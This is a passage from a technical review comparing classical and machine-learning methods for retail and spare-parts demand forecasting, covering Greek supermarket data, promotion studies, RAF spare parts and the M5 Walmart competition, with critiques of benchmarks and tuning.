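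The eleven classical methods ranged from repeating the last day's sales to Croston's method, SBA and ADIDA. The seven machine-learning methods were boosted trees, a random forest, two neural networks, nearest neighbours, support vector regression and Gaussian processes. The last three of these predict from similar stretches of past sales. One of the neural networks was "Bayesian", meaning that its training discourages extreme weights.

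The table shows RMSSE and bias for most of the methods. The last two columns give the RMSSE of the pooled versions, first without and then with the two extra inputs that measure how sparse and how uneven a product's sales are.

| Method | RMSSE, one model per product | Bias, one model per product | RMSSE, pooled | RMSSE, pooled with two extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.026 | 0.648 | 1.046 | 1.052 |
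| Random forest | 1.033 | 0.660 | 1.048 | 1.037 |
| Support vector regression | 1.036 | 0.670 | 1.070 | 1.059 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.036 | 0.684 | 1.052 | 1.055 |
| SBA | 1.069 | 0.757 | – | – |
| Gaussian processes | 1.073 | 0.760 | 1.082 | 1.083 |
| Croston's method | 1.080 | 0.773 | – | – |
| Neural network | 1.095 | 0.817 | 1.076 | 1.067 |
| Bayesian neural network | 1.123 | 0.877 | 1.077 | 1.066 |
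| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.127 | 0.881 | – | – |
| Moving average (2 to 5 days) | 1.200 | 1.065 | – | – |
| Repeating the last day's sales | 1.236 | 1.141 | – | – |

Boosted trees fitted to each product had an error 4% lower than SBA, the best classical method, and 5% lower than Croston's method. The ordinary neural network did worse than both classical methods. The best and worst machine-learning methods differed by 9%, more than the difference between the trees and SBA.

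The trees reduced bias by more, to 14% below SBA and 16% below Croston's method. Averaging over 24 days cancels much of the random variation that dominates daily errors, so differences between methods show more clearly in bias. Bias also matters more to a buyer, because an order covers several weeks of sales and a forecast that is slightly low every day leaves the shelf empty before the next delivery.

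The trees may have done little more than average each product's sales over a longer period than exponential smoothing does. With flat 24-day forecasts and no prices, they could beat the classical methods only by estimating each product's average sales better. Exponential smoothing bases this estimate mainly on recent sales. If a product's true average never changes, smoothing with a constant $\alpha$ raises the expected squared error by a fraction $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ compared with knowing the average exactly. That is 5% for a constant of 0.1 and 18% for 0.3, or about 3% and 8% in RMSSE. The trees' lead was similar, at 4% over SBA and 9% over simple smoothing. A comparison with the plain average of all past sales would have tested this explanation, but that average is not among the eleven classical methods. Spiliotis and colleagues also tried choosing the constant for simple smoothing from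 a wider range, and its accuracy hardly changed, which counts against the explanation.

They also ranked all 18 methods on every series and tested whether the average ranks within each demand class differed by more than chance. On smooth and erratic products, the tree-based methods ranked significantly better than the classical ones. On intermittent and lumpy products, SBA's average rank did not differ significantly from those of the best machine-learning methods. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the data include only 240 intermittent and 470 lumpy products. The margin of error is more than twice as wide for intermittent products as for erratic ones. The random forest still had the best average rank on both intermittent and lumpy products.

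Accurate forecasts did not require much computing time. On an eight-core server, boosted trees took a little over two minutes to forecast all 3,300 products and SBA took 14 seconds. The Bayesian neural network took more than five hours and was less accurate than either.

### Why pooling helped the networks and hurt the trees

Pooled models have the better theoretical guarantee, but in the Greek test pooling improved only the neural networks. With the two extra inputs, it lowered the error of the ordinary network by 2.5% and that of the Bayesian network by 5.1%, which made both as accurate as SBA. The other five machine-learning methods became less accurate, boosted trees by about 2%.

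Spiliotis and colleagues attribute this to the number of quantities each method has to estimate. A neural network has many weights, and one product's sales provide too little data to estimate them reliably, so more data helps a lot. Trees and nearest neighbours work well with sparse, noisy data, so they gain less from extra data. This explains why pooling did not help the trees, but not why it made their forecasts worse.

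The design of the pooled models offers two likely reasons. One is that they were trained on little data. A product sold all year has about 215 days of sales before the first forecast, which yields roughly 200 windows of past sales for training. The pooled models used only three windows per product, so they had 9,900 in total instead of some 600,000. For the trees, the comparison was therefore between models trained on about 200 examples from the product itself and models trained on 9,900 examples, nearly all from other products.

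The other reason is that the pooled models had less information about each product. Trees fitted to one product estimate its average sales from its entire history. The pooled trees had no product code and received at most the last 24 days of sales, so they had to infer the average from those days. This is the memory problem that Montero-Manso and Hyndman described. The two extra inputs supplied a little of the missing information and improved the random forest from 1.048 to 1.037, but they did not improve the boosted trees. Adding each product's long-run average sales as an input would have addressed the problem more directly.

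The Greek data also cover only a single year and contain no explanatory variables or product categories, limits that Spiliotis and colleagues acknowledge. The models had no inputs describing the rare effects that pooling should help most with, so the result is poor evidence against training trees on many products at once.

### What promotions and special days add

Exponential smoothing tends to forecast too low during a promotion and too high just afterwards. *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail* (Hewage, Perera and Bandara, 2025) analyses US supermarket data in which a frozen pizza sells an average of 18 units in a normal week, 61 during promotions and 14 just afterwards, when customers still have stock at home. Smoothing with a constant of 0.2 forecasts 18 for the promotion week, when sales are 61, and 27 for the next week, when sales are 14.

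Many retailers account for promotions with a base-lift method. They estimate normal sales from the weeks without promotions and add the average increase from past promotions. This works for typical promotions, but it adds the same increase for a 10% discount as for a 40% discount with a display at the entrance. A machine-learning model can use details such as discount size and display location if the data include them.

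Ali, Sayın and colleagues (2009), in *SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions*, compared forecasting methods on SKU-store sales from a European grocery retailer. They varied the technique, the inputs and the number of sales series used to fit each model. Their most elaborate version used regression trees with inputs built from the sales and promotions of the product and of related products and stores. Simple time-series techniques did very well in weeks without promotions, but the trees were substantially more accurate in promotion weeks. Pooling data across series almost always helped, and richer inputs improved accuracy only with the advanced techniques.

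*Demand forecasting for fast-moving products in grocery retail* (Moskalev, 2019) reviews the study and adds that the machine-learning techniques had no advantage over exponential smoothing in ordinary weeks. A chain's overall gain therefore depends on how much it promotes. If a tenth of the weeks have promotions and a model cuts the error by 30% in those weeks alone, the average of the weekly percentage gains is only 3%. The financial benefit can be larger, because promotion weeks have the highest sales and the largest errors. The study is dated because it used single regression trees, years before XGBoost and LightGBM. Its separation of promotion weeks from ordinary weeks is still useful, because an average over all weeks does not show where the gain arises.

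Holidays pose a similar problem, except that everyone knows their dates in advance. Huber and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *Daily retail demand forecasting using machine learning*, studied a bakery chain that had to plan production and orders for days such as public holidays, when demand differs sharply from normal. They forecast daily demand for each product category in each store, using methods that included a seasonal benchmark, linear regression, exponential smoothing, neural networks and boosted trees. The machine-learning methods were more accurate. Huber's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods* (2019), found that data-driven methods substantially outperform traditional ones "if the dataset is large enough".

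This study is also old now, and its series are easier to forecast than most in this report. A category such as bread rolls sells every day in every store, so a holiday effect stands out, whereas it barely shows in the sales of a single product that sells two units a week. Forecast errors are also unusually expensive for bakery goods, since staff discard whatever they do not sell in time.

*Machine Learning Outperforms Classical Forecasting on Horticultural Sales Predictions* compared nine machine-learning methods with three classical ones, and XGBoost was the most accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its advantage was larger on data that covered several seasons, and adding weather and holiday data improved the forecasts further. Plants and flowers are a favourable case for machine learning because their sales depend heavily on the weather and the time of year.

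More recent evidence on promotions is less one-sided. Hewage and colleagues used 3,364 weekly series, covering 55 products in up to 75 stores, and forecast the last 26 of 156 weeks. They compared LightGBM, XGBoost, a random forest and two neural networks with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a base-lift method. The machine-learning methods handled the swings caused by promotions well, but the base-lift method performed about equally well, though it required extra data cleaning. The tree methods predicted that sales would fall after a promotion, but they got the size of the fall right only when one input marked each week as normal, promotion or post-promotion.

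Hewage and colleagues labelled a week as post-promotion partly by comparing its actual sales with the estimated normal level, and a retailer doesn't know those sales when it makes the forecast. If they labelled the test weeks the same way, every method that used the label, including the base-lift method, had information that would be unavailable in practice. They also left all the machine-learning models at their default settings, which probably makes these models look weaker than they could be. The two flaws may bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the near-tie is hard to interpret.

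### Half a year ahead at a Southeast European chain

Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) used far more detailed inputs in *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*. Their data cover 46,841 SKU-store series for hygiene products in 446 stores of a large Southeast European chain. The average series has 727 days, 492 of them without a sale. The inputs include prices, promotions, holidays, pension days, and the prices of competitors within a kilometre. The researchers removed products that were out of stock or unavailable, so that a zero would more likely mean a lack of demand.

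The researchers forecast 182 days of sales and measured the errors on weekly totals. They compared XGBoost, LightGBM, four classical benchmarks and three neural networks designed for forecasting (N-BEATS, N-HiTS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer). They trained each machine-learning method both as separate models for 27 product groups and as a single model for the whole category. The researchers call the group models "local", but each was trained on about 1,700 series on average, so both versions are global models in the sense used here. They then filled in the missing values with another neural network, SAITS, and repeated the training.

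| RMSSE | One model per group | One model for the category | One model per group, gaps filled | One model for the category, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.732 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.595 | 0.601 | 1.307 | 0.964 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.945 | 1.708 | 1.893 | 0.867 |
| N-BEATS | 1.482 | 1.670 | 1.867 | 0.954 |
| N-HiTS | 1.537 | 1.670 | 1.987 | 0.946 |

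The tree-based models were more accurate than the neural networks in nearly every setting. XGBoost also trained on the whole category in 15 minutes, while N-BEATS took almost two and a half hours for a single pass through the data and the Temporal Fusion Transformer took about three days. The group models were slightly more accurate than the category models, by 3% for XGBoost and 1% for LightGBM. Once a model has well over a thousand series to learn from, adding the rest of the category evidently does little to improve its accuracy.

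Filling in the missing days made the tree models much less accurate. The filled-in values varied far less than real sales. In one product group, their standard deviation was 0.53, compared with 5.42 for the original values, and their maximum was 23, compared with 353. Tree models can skip missing days, so the added rows contributed little except misleading examples. Filling the gaps did help the category-wide neural networks, which read a series in order and need a value for every day. It cut their error by 43% to 49%, but they were still less accurate than XGBoost trained on the original data.

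The size of the trees' lead is less reliable than its direction, because the models forecast under different conditions. Each neural network forecast all 182 days at once, while the trees forecast one day ahead and received each day's actual sales before forecasting the next. A chain that plans in January for June does not yet know May's sales, so the trees' score of 0.593 applies to forecasts updated daily, not to those made half a year ahead. Hobor and colleagues tested whether daily updating would help the networks, and found them equally accurate or worse. They did not report testing the trees on all 182 days without updates.

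The networks may also have been poorly trained. With one model per group, N-BEATS forecast total sales 74% too high and N-HiTS 85% too high. For the whole category, the two networks have identical scores on all eight error measures, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a mistake in the runs or in the table. The researchers also chose some of the inputs with a procedure built on LightGBM, which favours inputs that trees can use.

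The classical benchmarks did very badly, with an RMSSE of 1.476 for simple averaging of past sales, 1.795 for SBA and 4.369 for exponential smoothing. Simple exponential smoothing is itself a weighted average of past sales, so its error should not be three times that of the plain average. A version that fits a trend to noisy sales and extends it for 26 weeks could produce errors this large, though the paper does not examine the cause. The classical methods had no data on prices or promotions, so XGBoost's 60% lead over the plain average reflects a better method, more information and, possibly, daily updates.

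### A thesis in which regression beat neural networks

Moskalev found the opposite ranking for products that sell steadily and have long sales histories. The work is a master's thesis of limited scope, written at Aalto University with advisers from the software company Relex. Moskalev selected 100 SKU-store series from a European supermarket chain with 13 stores. Each series had over four years of daily sales, at least 10,000 units sold and fewer than 3% of days without a sale.

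The winning method was dynamic harmonic regression, a classical regression with seasonal terms:

$$\ln(y_t+1) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{j,t} + \sum_k \left[a_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{m} + b_k \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right] + \eta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the sales on day $t$, and the $x_{j,t}$ are explanatory variables (a promotion marker, temperature and wind speed). The sine and cosine terms repeat every $m$ days, so they can describe a weekly or yearly pattern with a few weights. The remaining error $\eta_t$ follows an ARIMA model, so that unexpectedly high sales today raise the forecast for tomorrow. All the weights are estimated from the history of one product in one store.

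Moskalev compared this regression with ordinary neural networks and LSTMs, also fitted to one series at a time, over 53 consecutive weekly forecasts. Among seven methods, the regression had an average rank of 1.4 on absolute error, while the best neural network had 3.5 and a seasonal benchmark that repeats earlier sales had 7.0. The regression's percentage error was about 4 points lower than that of the best ordinary network and 5 points lower than that of the best LSTM. Percentage error is usable here because these products sell nearly every day and Moskalev skipped the days without sales. The regression's lead over the LSTM was 8 points on the 25 most erratic series and under 3 points on the 25 most stable.

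These products suit the regression. Four years of steady sales are enough to estimate its few weights accurately, whereas the neural networks had far more weights to estimate from the same single series. The test included no boosted trees or pooled models, which are the strongest machine-learning candidates. Tuning also favoured the regression. Moskalev checked its settings on 53 separate weekly forecasts, but to save time he used only eight longer blocks for the ordinary network and five for the LSTM. He was unable to train each network several times and average the results, although he described this as standard practice. The thesis shows that a well-specified regression with promotions and weather is a strong benchmark for fast sellers, but it does not show that the regression would beat LightGBM trained on the whole assortment.

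Classical methods can also win when a company has very little data. Ramosaj, Ramosaj and Widmer (2024), in *How to improve accessories sales forecasting of a medium-sized Swiss enterprise?*, forecast a year of monthly accessory sales from the previous four years. Seasonal ARIMA with an explanatory variable beat all the machine-learning methods they tried, including a random forest. With twelve past months as inputs, 48 months of history give only 36 training examples per item. The explanatory variable was a forecast by the company's account managers, so part of the model's accuracy came from their knowledge of their customers.

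### How benchmarks and tuning tilt the comparison

A test at a single company can show which method would have worked best on that company's products, in the months covered and with the inputs available. It is most informative when researchers change one thing at a time, as Ali and colleagues did with techniques and inputs. It is a poor guide to the size of the gain at other companies, partly because the measured gain depends so much on the benchmark.

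In the Greek results, the gain from machine learning depended on the benchmark. The RMSSE of the same boosted-tree forecasts was 4% lower than that of SBA, 9% lower than simple smoothing, 15% lower than a short moving average, 17% lower than repeating the last day's sales and 30% lower than repeating the sales of the same day last week. Reporting only the last comparison would be accurate but very misleading. For sparse series, a fair test needs at least SBA and the plain average of past sales. When the machine-learning model uses promotions, the test also needs a benchmark that uses them, such as the base-lift method or a regression like Moskalev's.

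Unequal tuning is harder to spot, because papers rarely report how much effort went into tuning the losing methods. Spiliotis and colleagues let boosted trees choose among up to 480 combinations of settings, including the length of the input window, but kept the smoothing constants of Croston's method and SBA at 0.1. Classical methods have less to tune, so some imbalance is unavoidable. But 0.1 is a conventional value that may not be the best choice for these products, and testing a few others would have taken seconds.

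A test on thousands of products also contains less evidence than that number suggests, because products at one chain are not independent. If the autumn of 2017 happened to suit one method, it did so for thousands of Greek products at once, and a significance test that treats the series as independent does not allow for this. Adding forecast dates helps more than adding products. Moskalev's 53 weekly forecasts cover a full year, though for only 100 series, whereas the four Greek rounds don't show how the trees would have done in spring or summer.

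## Tests on sporadic demand: spare parts and slow-moving items

The Greek products and the products in Moskalev's supermarket data sell on most days, but many products do not. Much of the research on long gaps between sales concerns spare parts, which companies stock to repair vehicles, aircraft and machines and may need only a few times a year. Researchers have compared neural networks with Croston's method on sporadic demand since at least 2004, and more recently have added boosted trees. The results conflict, in large part because of how the studies measure error.

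### Why sparse series leave little to learn

A common test set contains 5,000 spare parts that the UK's Royal Air Force (RAF) used between 1996 and 2002. Each part has 84 months of data, and 90% of the monthly figures are zero, so the average part has demand in only about eight months. If the true chance of demand is 10% a month, an estimate from 84 months will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, a third of the true value. A seasonal pattern is even harder to estimate, because on average a part has demand in only 0.7 of its seven Januaries.

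When demand is rare, even a method that found a real pattern would gain little accuracy, because nearly all of the error comes from not knowing which month the demand will fall in. Suppose the chance that a customer needs one unit is 5% in half of the months and 15% in the others. A constant forecast of 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.09. A forecaster who knew exactly which months were which would have an error of 0.0875, which lowers the root mean squared error by only 1.4%. For a fast seller that averages 50 units in some months and 150 in others, with ordinary random variation around those averages, the same knowledge would cut the root mean squared error by about 80%.

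Tests on real parts gave similar results. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods that each model one series at a time. The simplest uses the part's past demand as the distribution of its future demand, so its average forecast is the past average. On the RAF parts, its RMSSE was 0.703, against 0.702 for the best of the eleven. On 280 Walmart series with about half as many zeros and more than five years of daily history, the best method's error was 8% below that of the past average (0.830 against 0.899).

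The bias of absolute error towards a forecast of zero also showed up in the RAF test. Seven of the eleven methods had the same score for their median forecast, presumably because all seven forecast zero.

### One neural network for each part

Gutierrez, Solis and Mukhopadhyay (2008), in *Lumpy Demand Forecasting Using Neural Networks*, ran what they believed to be the first test of neural networks on lumpy demand. They used 24 series of 967 daily observations each and a very small network with two inputs, the last day's demand and the number of days between the last two sales. The network generally beat simple exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA on three error measures. Few spare parts have close to 967 observations, because companies often record demand for them monthly.

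Kourentzes (2013), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasts with Neural Networks*, tested networks on much shorter histories. He simulated 1,000 parts using the demand sizes and gaps observed in 3,000 series of car parts, and trained each method on 36 months of data. One network forecast the size of a sale and the gap between sales separately, then divided the size by the gap, as Croston did. The other forecast the demand rate directly. The networks had up to 22 weights, so to limit overfitting he penalised large weights and took the median of five training runs.

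Kourentzes then simulated a warehouse that ordered stock every month using each method's forecasts, with three months between order and delivery. The table gives results for seven of his 13 methods when the warehouse aimed for a 95% service level. Stock and unmet demand are in multiples of a part's average sale.

| Method | Average rank on absolute error (1 is best) | Probability of no stockout | Stock held | Unmet demand |
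|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston's method | 3.2 | 89.5% | 371 | 16.5 |
| SBA | 3.6 | 89.1% | 394 | 16.8 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 6.5 | 90.9% | 447 | 14.2 |
| Network, size and gap | 7.4 | 92.4% | 459 | 11.9 |
| Gutierrez's network, retrained | 9.3 | 94.0% | 530 | 9.7 |
| Network, demand rate | 11.4 | 95.5% | 571 | 7.4 |
| Repeating the last month's demand | 12.1 | 97.0% | 798 | 5.0 |

The networks forecast less accurately than Croston's method and SBA but ran out of stock less often. Kourentzes concluded that networks suit sporadic demand and that accuracy measures can mislead. He gives the example of a part with demand of 0, 0 and 9 over three months. A forecast of 3 a month leads to ordering exactly the right amount, but its absolute errors add up to 12. A forecast of zero would leave the shelf empty, but its absolute errors add up to 9.

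His stock rule offers another explanation for the higher service. The warehouse orders up to the level

$$S = \hat D + k\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat D$ is the forecast demand until delivery, $k$ is a safety factor that rises with the service target, and $\hat\sigma$ is the typical size of the method's forecast error. A less accurate method has a larger $\hat\sigma$, so it holds more stock and runs out less often. Repeating the last month's demand, the least accurate method of all, gave the best service and held twice as much stock as SBA.

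A fair comparison therefore has to hold either stock or service constant. With its target raised to 99%, Croston's method avoided stockouts 92.4% of the time and held 438 units of stock. The size-and-gap network did equally well at the 95% target with 459 units. In Kourentzes's plot of stock against unmet demand, the networks and SBA are at about the same level. His results suggest that the networks gave better service mostly by holding more stock, and that they were about as good as the classical methods when stock was equal.

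*Single-hidden layer neural networks for forecasting intermittent demand* (Lolli, Gamberini and colleagues, 2017) tested neural networks on 24 real weekly series of demand for car parts. Most series had 61 to 84 weeks, and the networks learned from the first 65% of each. In forecasts one week ahead, networks trained by back-propagation, the standard training method, had an absolute error of 76% of average demand, compared with 81% for Croston's method and SBA. For three-week totals, the errors were 46% and 51%.

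This is weaker support for networks than it appears. Lolli and colleagues compared the best result from ten network variants with the best from several versions of the two classical methods, and chose both using the test weeks. This favours the networks, which were the more varied group. Lolli and colleagues also found that error rises steadily with the average gap between sales. Their fitted line puts the error at about 102% of average demand when a part sells every second week, no better than the 100% from always forecasting zero.

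### Boosted trees and pooled networks on spare parts

In their critical review *Intermittent demand forecasting for spare parts*, Pinçe, Turrini and Meissner (2021) judged that neural networks were still the most relevant AI approach to the problem. Researchers have since tested boosted trees several times on the same kind of data.

Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, compared two boosted-tree models with classical methods on the 5,000 RAF parts. IMAPA, one of the classical methods, extends ADIDA by averaging forecasts from several block lengths. The table gives their results for forecasts of the last three and last twelve months.

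| Method | RMSSE, 3 months | RMSSE, 12 months | Absolute error, 3 months | Absolute error, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | 0.456 | 0.624 | 2.38 | 2.28 |
| IMAPA | 0.462 | 0.604 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| SBA | 0.512 | 0.626 | 2.77 | 2.67 |
| CatBoost | 0.710 | 0.704 | 2.32 | 1.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.952 | 1.268 | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| IMAPA and CatBoost combined | 0.417 | 0.596 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

Over twelve months, CatBoost's absolute error was 28% lower than SBA's, but its RMSSE was 12% higher. Kislinskii and Hameed attribute the difference to occasional large errors, which weigh more when squared. Forecasts close to zero would also produce this pattern.

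The inputs may also have held the trees back. The sales columns cover at most six months, and a part with a 10% chance of demand each month has six empty months in a row about half the time. In those cases, a model trained on all parts would have almost nothing to distinguish a part that sells once a year from one that no longer sells. A model trained on a single such part would have about eight months with demand to learn from. Kislinskii and Hameed do not state which design they used.

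The combined method uses CatBoost to predict whether demand will occur and IMAPA to predict its size. Its RMSSE was 10% lower than IMAPA's over three months but only 1% lower over twelve. Its absolute error was 19–25% lower, probably in part because the classifier moves forecasts towards zero. Each figure comes from a single test period, so the three-month gain could be partly luck.

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) ran the broadest comparison, testing 38 methods on 4,021 parts from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. They scored each method's accuracy by comparing its absolute error on a six-month total with that of a simple recent average. A weighted moving average had the best score, 0.80, and two pretrained models ranked just behind it. One LightGBM version came ninth with 1.06, XGBoost 23rd with 2.15 and Croston's method 35th with 3.38.

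They then replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every part in it was in stock. All methods used the same stock rule.

| Method | Orders filled completely | Stock, relative to repeating the last month's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 55.8% | 0.96 |
| LightGBM | 77.1% | 1.16 |
| TSB | 79.3% | 1.22 |
| SBA | 84.7% | 1.36 |
| Croston's method | 85.8% | 1.42 |
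| ADIDA | 90.6% | 1.49 |

The ranking tends to run opposite to the accuracy ranking, with a correlation of −0.56 across the 38 methods. Croston's method does badly on accuracy because it keeps forecasting some demand in months without any, but those forecasts also keep parts in stock. When Chin and colleagues tuned the safety factor to minimise each method's cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. LightGBM falls between the moving average and the Croston family on both service and stock, with no sign that it provides better service with the same stock.

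The reversal may not apply to ordinary shop products. Chin and colleagues also used a simpler service measure that they could calculate for other data. With that measure, the correlation was −0.58 for the company's parts, −0.17 for RAF parts and +0.36 for the monthly sales of 250 Walmart products. Adding up Walmart's sales by month removes most of the zeros, so the last figure is weak evidence about daily sales in a single store.

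### Too little signal, or the wrong test?

These results may mean that sparse series contain too little signal for any method to gain much, or that the early tests did not evaluate machine learning fairly. Gutierrez, Kourentzes and Lolli all fitted a separate network to each series, and none tried the pooled models that later did well on retail data.

The RAF results support the first reading, at least for the average forecast, where none of the eleven methods improved meaningfully on the past average. Chin and colleagues also ran four statistical tests for seasonality, which flagged at most 5.3% of their company's parts and 2.4% of the RAF parts as seasonal. When they ranked methods separately for 31 types of demand pattern, the differences were so small that the top 28 of the 38 methods were statistically indistinguishable.

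*Intermittent time series forecasting* is the closest test of the second reading because it compares pooled and single-series models on five data sets, including RAF and 2,493 series of monthly car-part sales. A small pooled network called TiDE generally did better than the single-series models at estimating the high levels of demand that safety stock depends on, such as the level that demand stays below 90% of the time. But for the average forecast on the RAF parts, the distribution of past demand had the lowest error. Pooling may help because data from unrelated parts can help estimate how large an occasional spike tends to be, even if it can't help predict when the next one will come.

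The comparison is inconclusive. The pooled and single-series models differ in form as well as in the data used to fit them, and the comparison omits Croston's method and SBA because they do not forecast a full distribution. LightGBM's results varied widely across ten training runs. It also used raw sales, while the neural networks used series rescaled to a common size, so the comparison is a weak test of pooled trees.

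A cleaner experiment would train the same boosted trees on the same inputs twice, once for each part separately and once on all parts together. It would include a product code or a long-run average among the inputs, forecast from several dates, measure squared error, and use both SBA and the past average as benchmarks. Spiliotis and colleagues came close to this design, but they had few sparse products and took only three training windows from each. Bai and Chu isolated pooling better by switching it on and off within one method, and found that its benefit was largest for short histories and nearly vanished for long ones. Both readings can be partly right, since pooling improves the estimate of a poorly known average but cannot predict when a random demand will occur.

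Other data may also supply some of the signal missing from past sales. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) describes forecasts that use the number, age and maintenance schedule of the machines in service. These forecasts work particularly well for very sparse demand from business customers, although the data can be costly to collect. A supplier that knows fifty pumps are due for an overhaul in March can expect demand for their seals even if the sales record is empty. None of the tests of trees and networks on spare parts included data on the machines in service. In the M5 competition, pooled trees could use prices and calendar events for thousands of slow-selling products, but their gains for a single product in a single store were still small.

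## Forecasting competitions: M5, the Kaggle sales contests and VN1

Competitions avoid two weaknesses of the tests that researchers run on their own. Contestants tune their own methods, so no entry loses because someone who favours another method tuned it poorly, and they forecast sales that they cannot see. Classical methods benefit less from the tuning, because they are mostly benchmarks that the organisers run with standard settings. M5 is the best documented of the retail contests, since the organisers published the test data and required prizewinners to explain their methods.

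### The M5 task and its score

Kaggle, an online platform where companies offer prizes for solving prediction problems, hosted M5 from March to June 2020. The organisers supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 foods, household goods and hobby products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, along with prices, events and food-aid days. The full record runs for 1,969 days, from January 2011 to June 2016. For the first three months, teams forecast a held-back period of 28 days, and a public leaderboard scored up to five entries a day from each team. The organisers then released the sales for those days, and teams forecast the next 28 days without feedback. Only this second period counted, and each team had to choose one set of forecasts for it.

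Teams submitted forecasts for the 30,490 product-store series. The organisers added these up into forecasts for larger units, such as a department in one store or all sales in one state, and scored twelve levels of detail with 42,840 series in all. The score is

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\ \sum_{i \in \ell} w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

where $\ell$ is a level, $i$ is a series at that level, and $w_i$ is the share of the series in dollar sales over the last 28 days before the forecast. The weights at each level add up to 1.

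Each level counts equally, however many series it contains, so the single series for the company total has as much influence on the score as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine levels above single products contain only 154 series but determine three-quarters of the score. Makridakis and colleagues, who organised the contest, had no particular business decision in mind and saw no obvious reason to weight the levels unequally. A retailer that only wants to restock shelves would have reason to give the product-store level more weight, because it needs those forecasts most.

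The organisers also ran 24 benchmark methods. Bottom-up exponential smoothing was the most accurate, with a score of 0.671. It automatically picks an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store, with a weekly pattern where the data support one. It then adds up these forecasts to get forecasts for the higher levels.

### The winning entries

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won with a score of 0.520, 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's. He trained one LightGBM model for each store (10 models), one for each product category in each store (30), and one for each department in each store (70). He built a recursive and a direct version of each, for a total of 220 models. The forecast for a product in a store is the plain average of the six models that cover it. In his own checks on the last four 28-day periods, the recursive models were more accurate on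 average but less stable, so he kept both kinds.

Im trained the models with a Tweedie loss in place of squared error. The Tweedie distribution describes the total of a random number of purchases, each of random size, so it allows for many days with no sales and a few with large ones. For sales $y$ and forecast $\mu$, the loss is

$$L(y,\mu) = \frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{p-1} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}, \qquad 1<p<2$$

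The constant forecast with the lowest average loss is the mean, so for the ten-day record in the first section it is 0.5, not zero. The mean also minimizes squared error, but fast sellers then dominate the fit because their errors are larger in units. The Tweedie distribution assumes that the variance grows as $\mu^p$, where $\mu$ is the mean. With $p$ at 1.5, a product selling 50 a day has 1,000 times the variance of one selling 0.5 a day, so an error of a few units on the fast seller has far less influence on the model than the same error on the slow one.

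Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong took third place with neural networks, scoring 0.536. They averaged 43 LSTM networks, saved at various stages while training 12 models. They used about 100 inputs similar to Im's and also used a Tweedie loss. Because a recursive network builds on its own earlier forecasts, they trained it on sampled forecasts instead of actual sales. They forecast single products more accurately than Im did.

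The other prizewinners used LightGBM. Matthias Anderer came second with models that used only calendar and price information, not past sales. He scaled their forecasts to match a neural network's forecasts for the five most aggregated levels. Masanori Miyahara, who came fourth, trained a separate model for each store and each week ahead. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, trained one model per department, then adjusted the forecasts so that each department's average sales in each store matched its average over the previous 28 days.

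Makridakis and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the top 50 entries used models trained on many series together. They obtained descriptions of only 17, so this is partly an inference. Most of those 17 used LightGBM in much the same way as Im, and many averaged several models. An equally weighted average of five entries, each the best at some level, would have beaten Im's score by 2%.

### Where the gain lay

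The table compares the winner with the neural networks that placed third and two classical benchmarks. "Smoothing with events" is an exponential smoothing model of total sales that also uses events and food-aid days.

| Level | Series | Bottom-up smoothing | Smoothing with events | Third place (networks) | Winner (LightGBM) | Winner's gain over bottom-up smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 1 | 0.426 | 0.350 | 0.236 | 0.199 | 53% |
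| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.319 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.421 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.438 | 0.308 | 0.277 | 42% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.397 | 0.365 | 34% |
| Category in a state | 9 | 0.577 | 0.590 | 0.405 | 0.390 | 32% |
| Department in a state | 21 | 0.654 | 0.692 | 0.496 | 0.474 | 28% |
| Category in a store | 30 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 25% |
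| Department in a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.600 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 1.026 | 0.950 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in a state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 4% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 22.4% |

About 94% of the winner's gain came from the nine levels above single products, and less than 2% came from the product-store level. The rest of the top 50 had a similar pattern. On average they improved on the benchmark by 40% for the company total, about 23% for departments, and 3% for the three product levels. Three of the 50 did worse than the benchmark on company-wide sales of single products.

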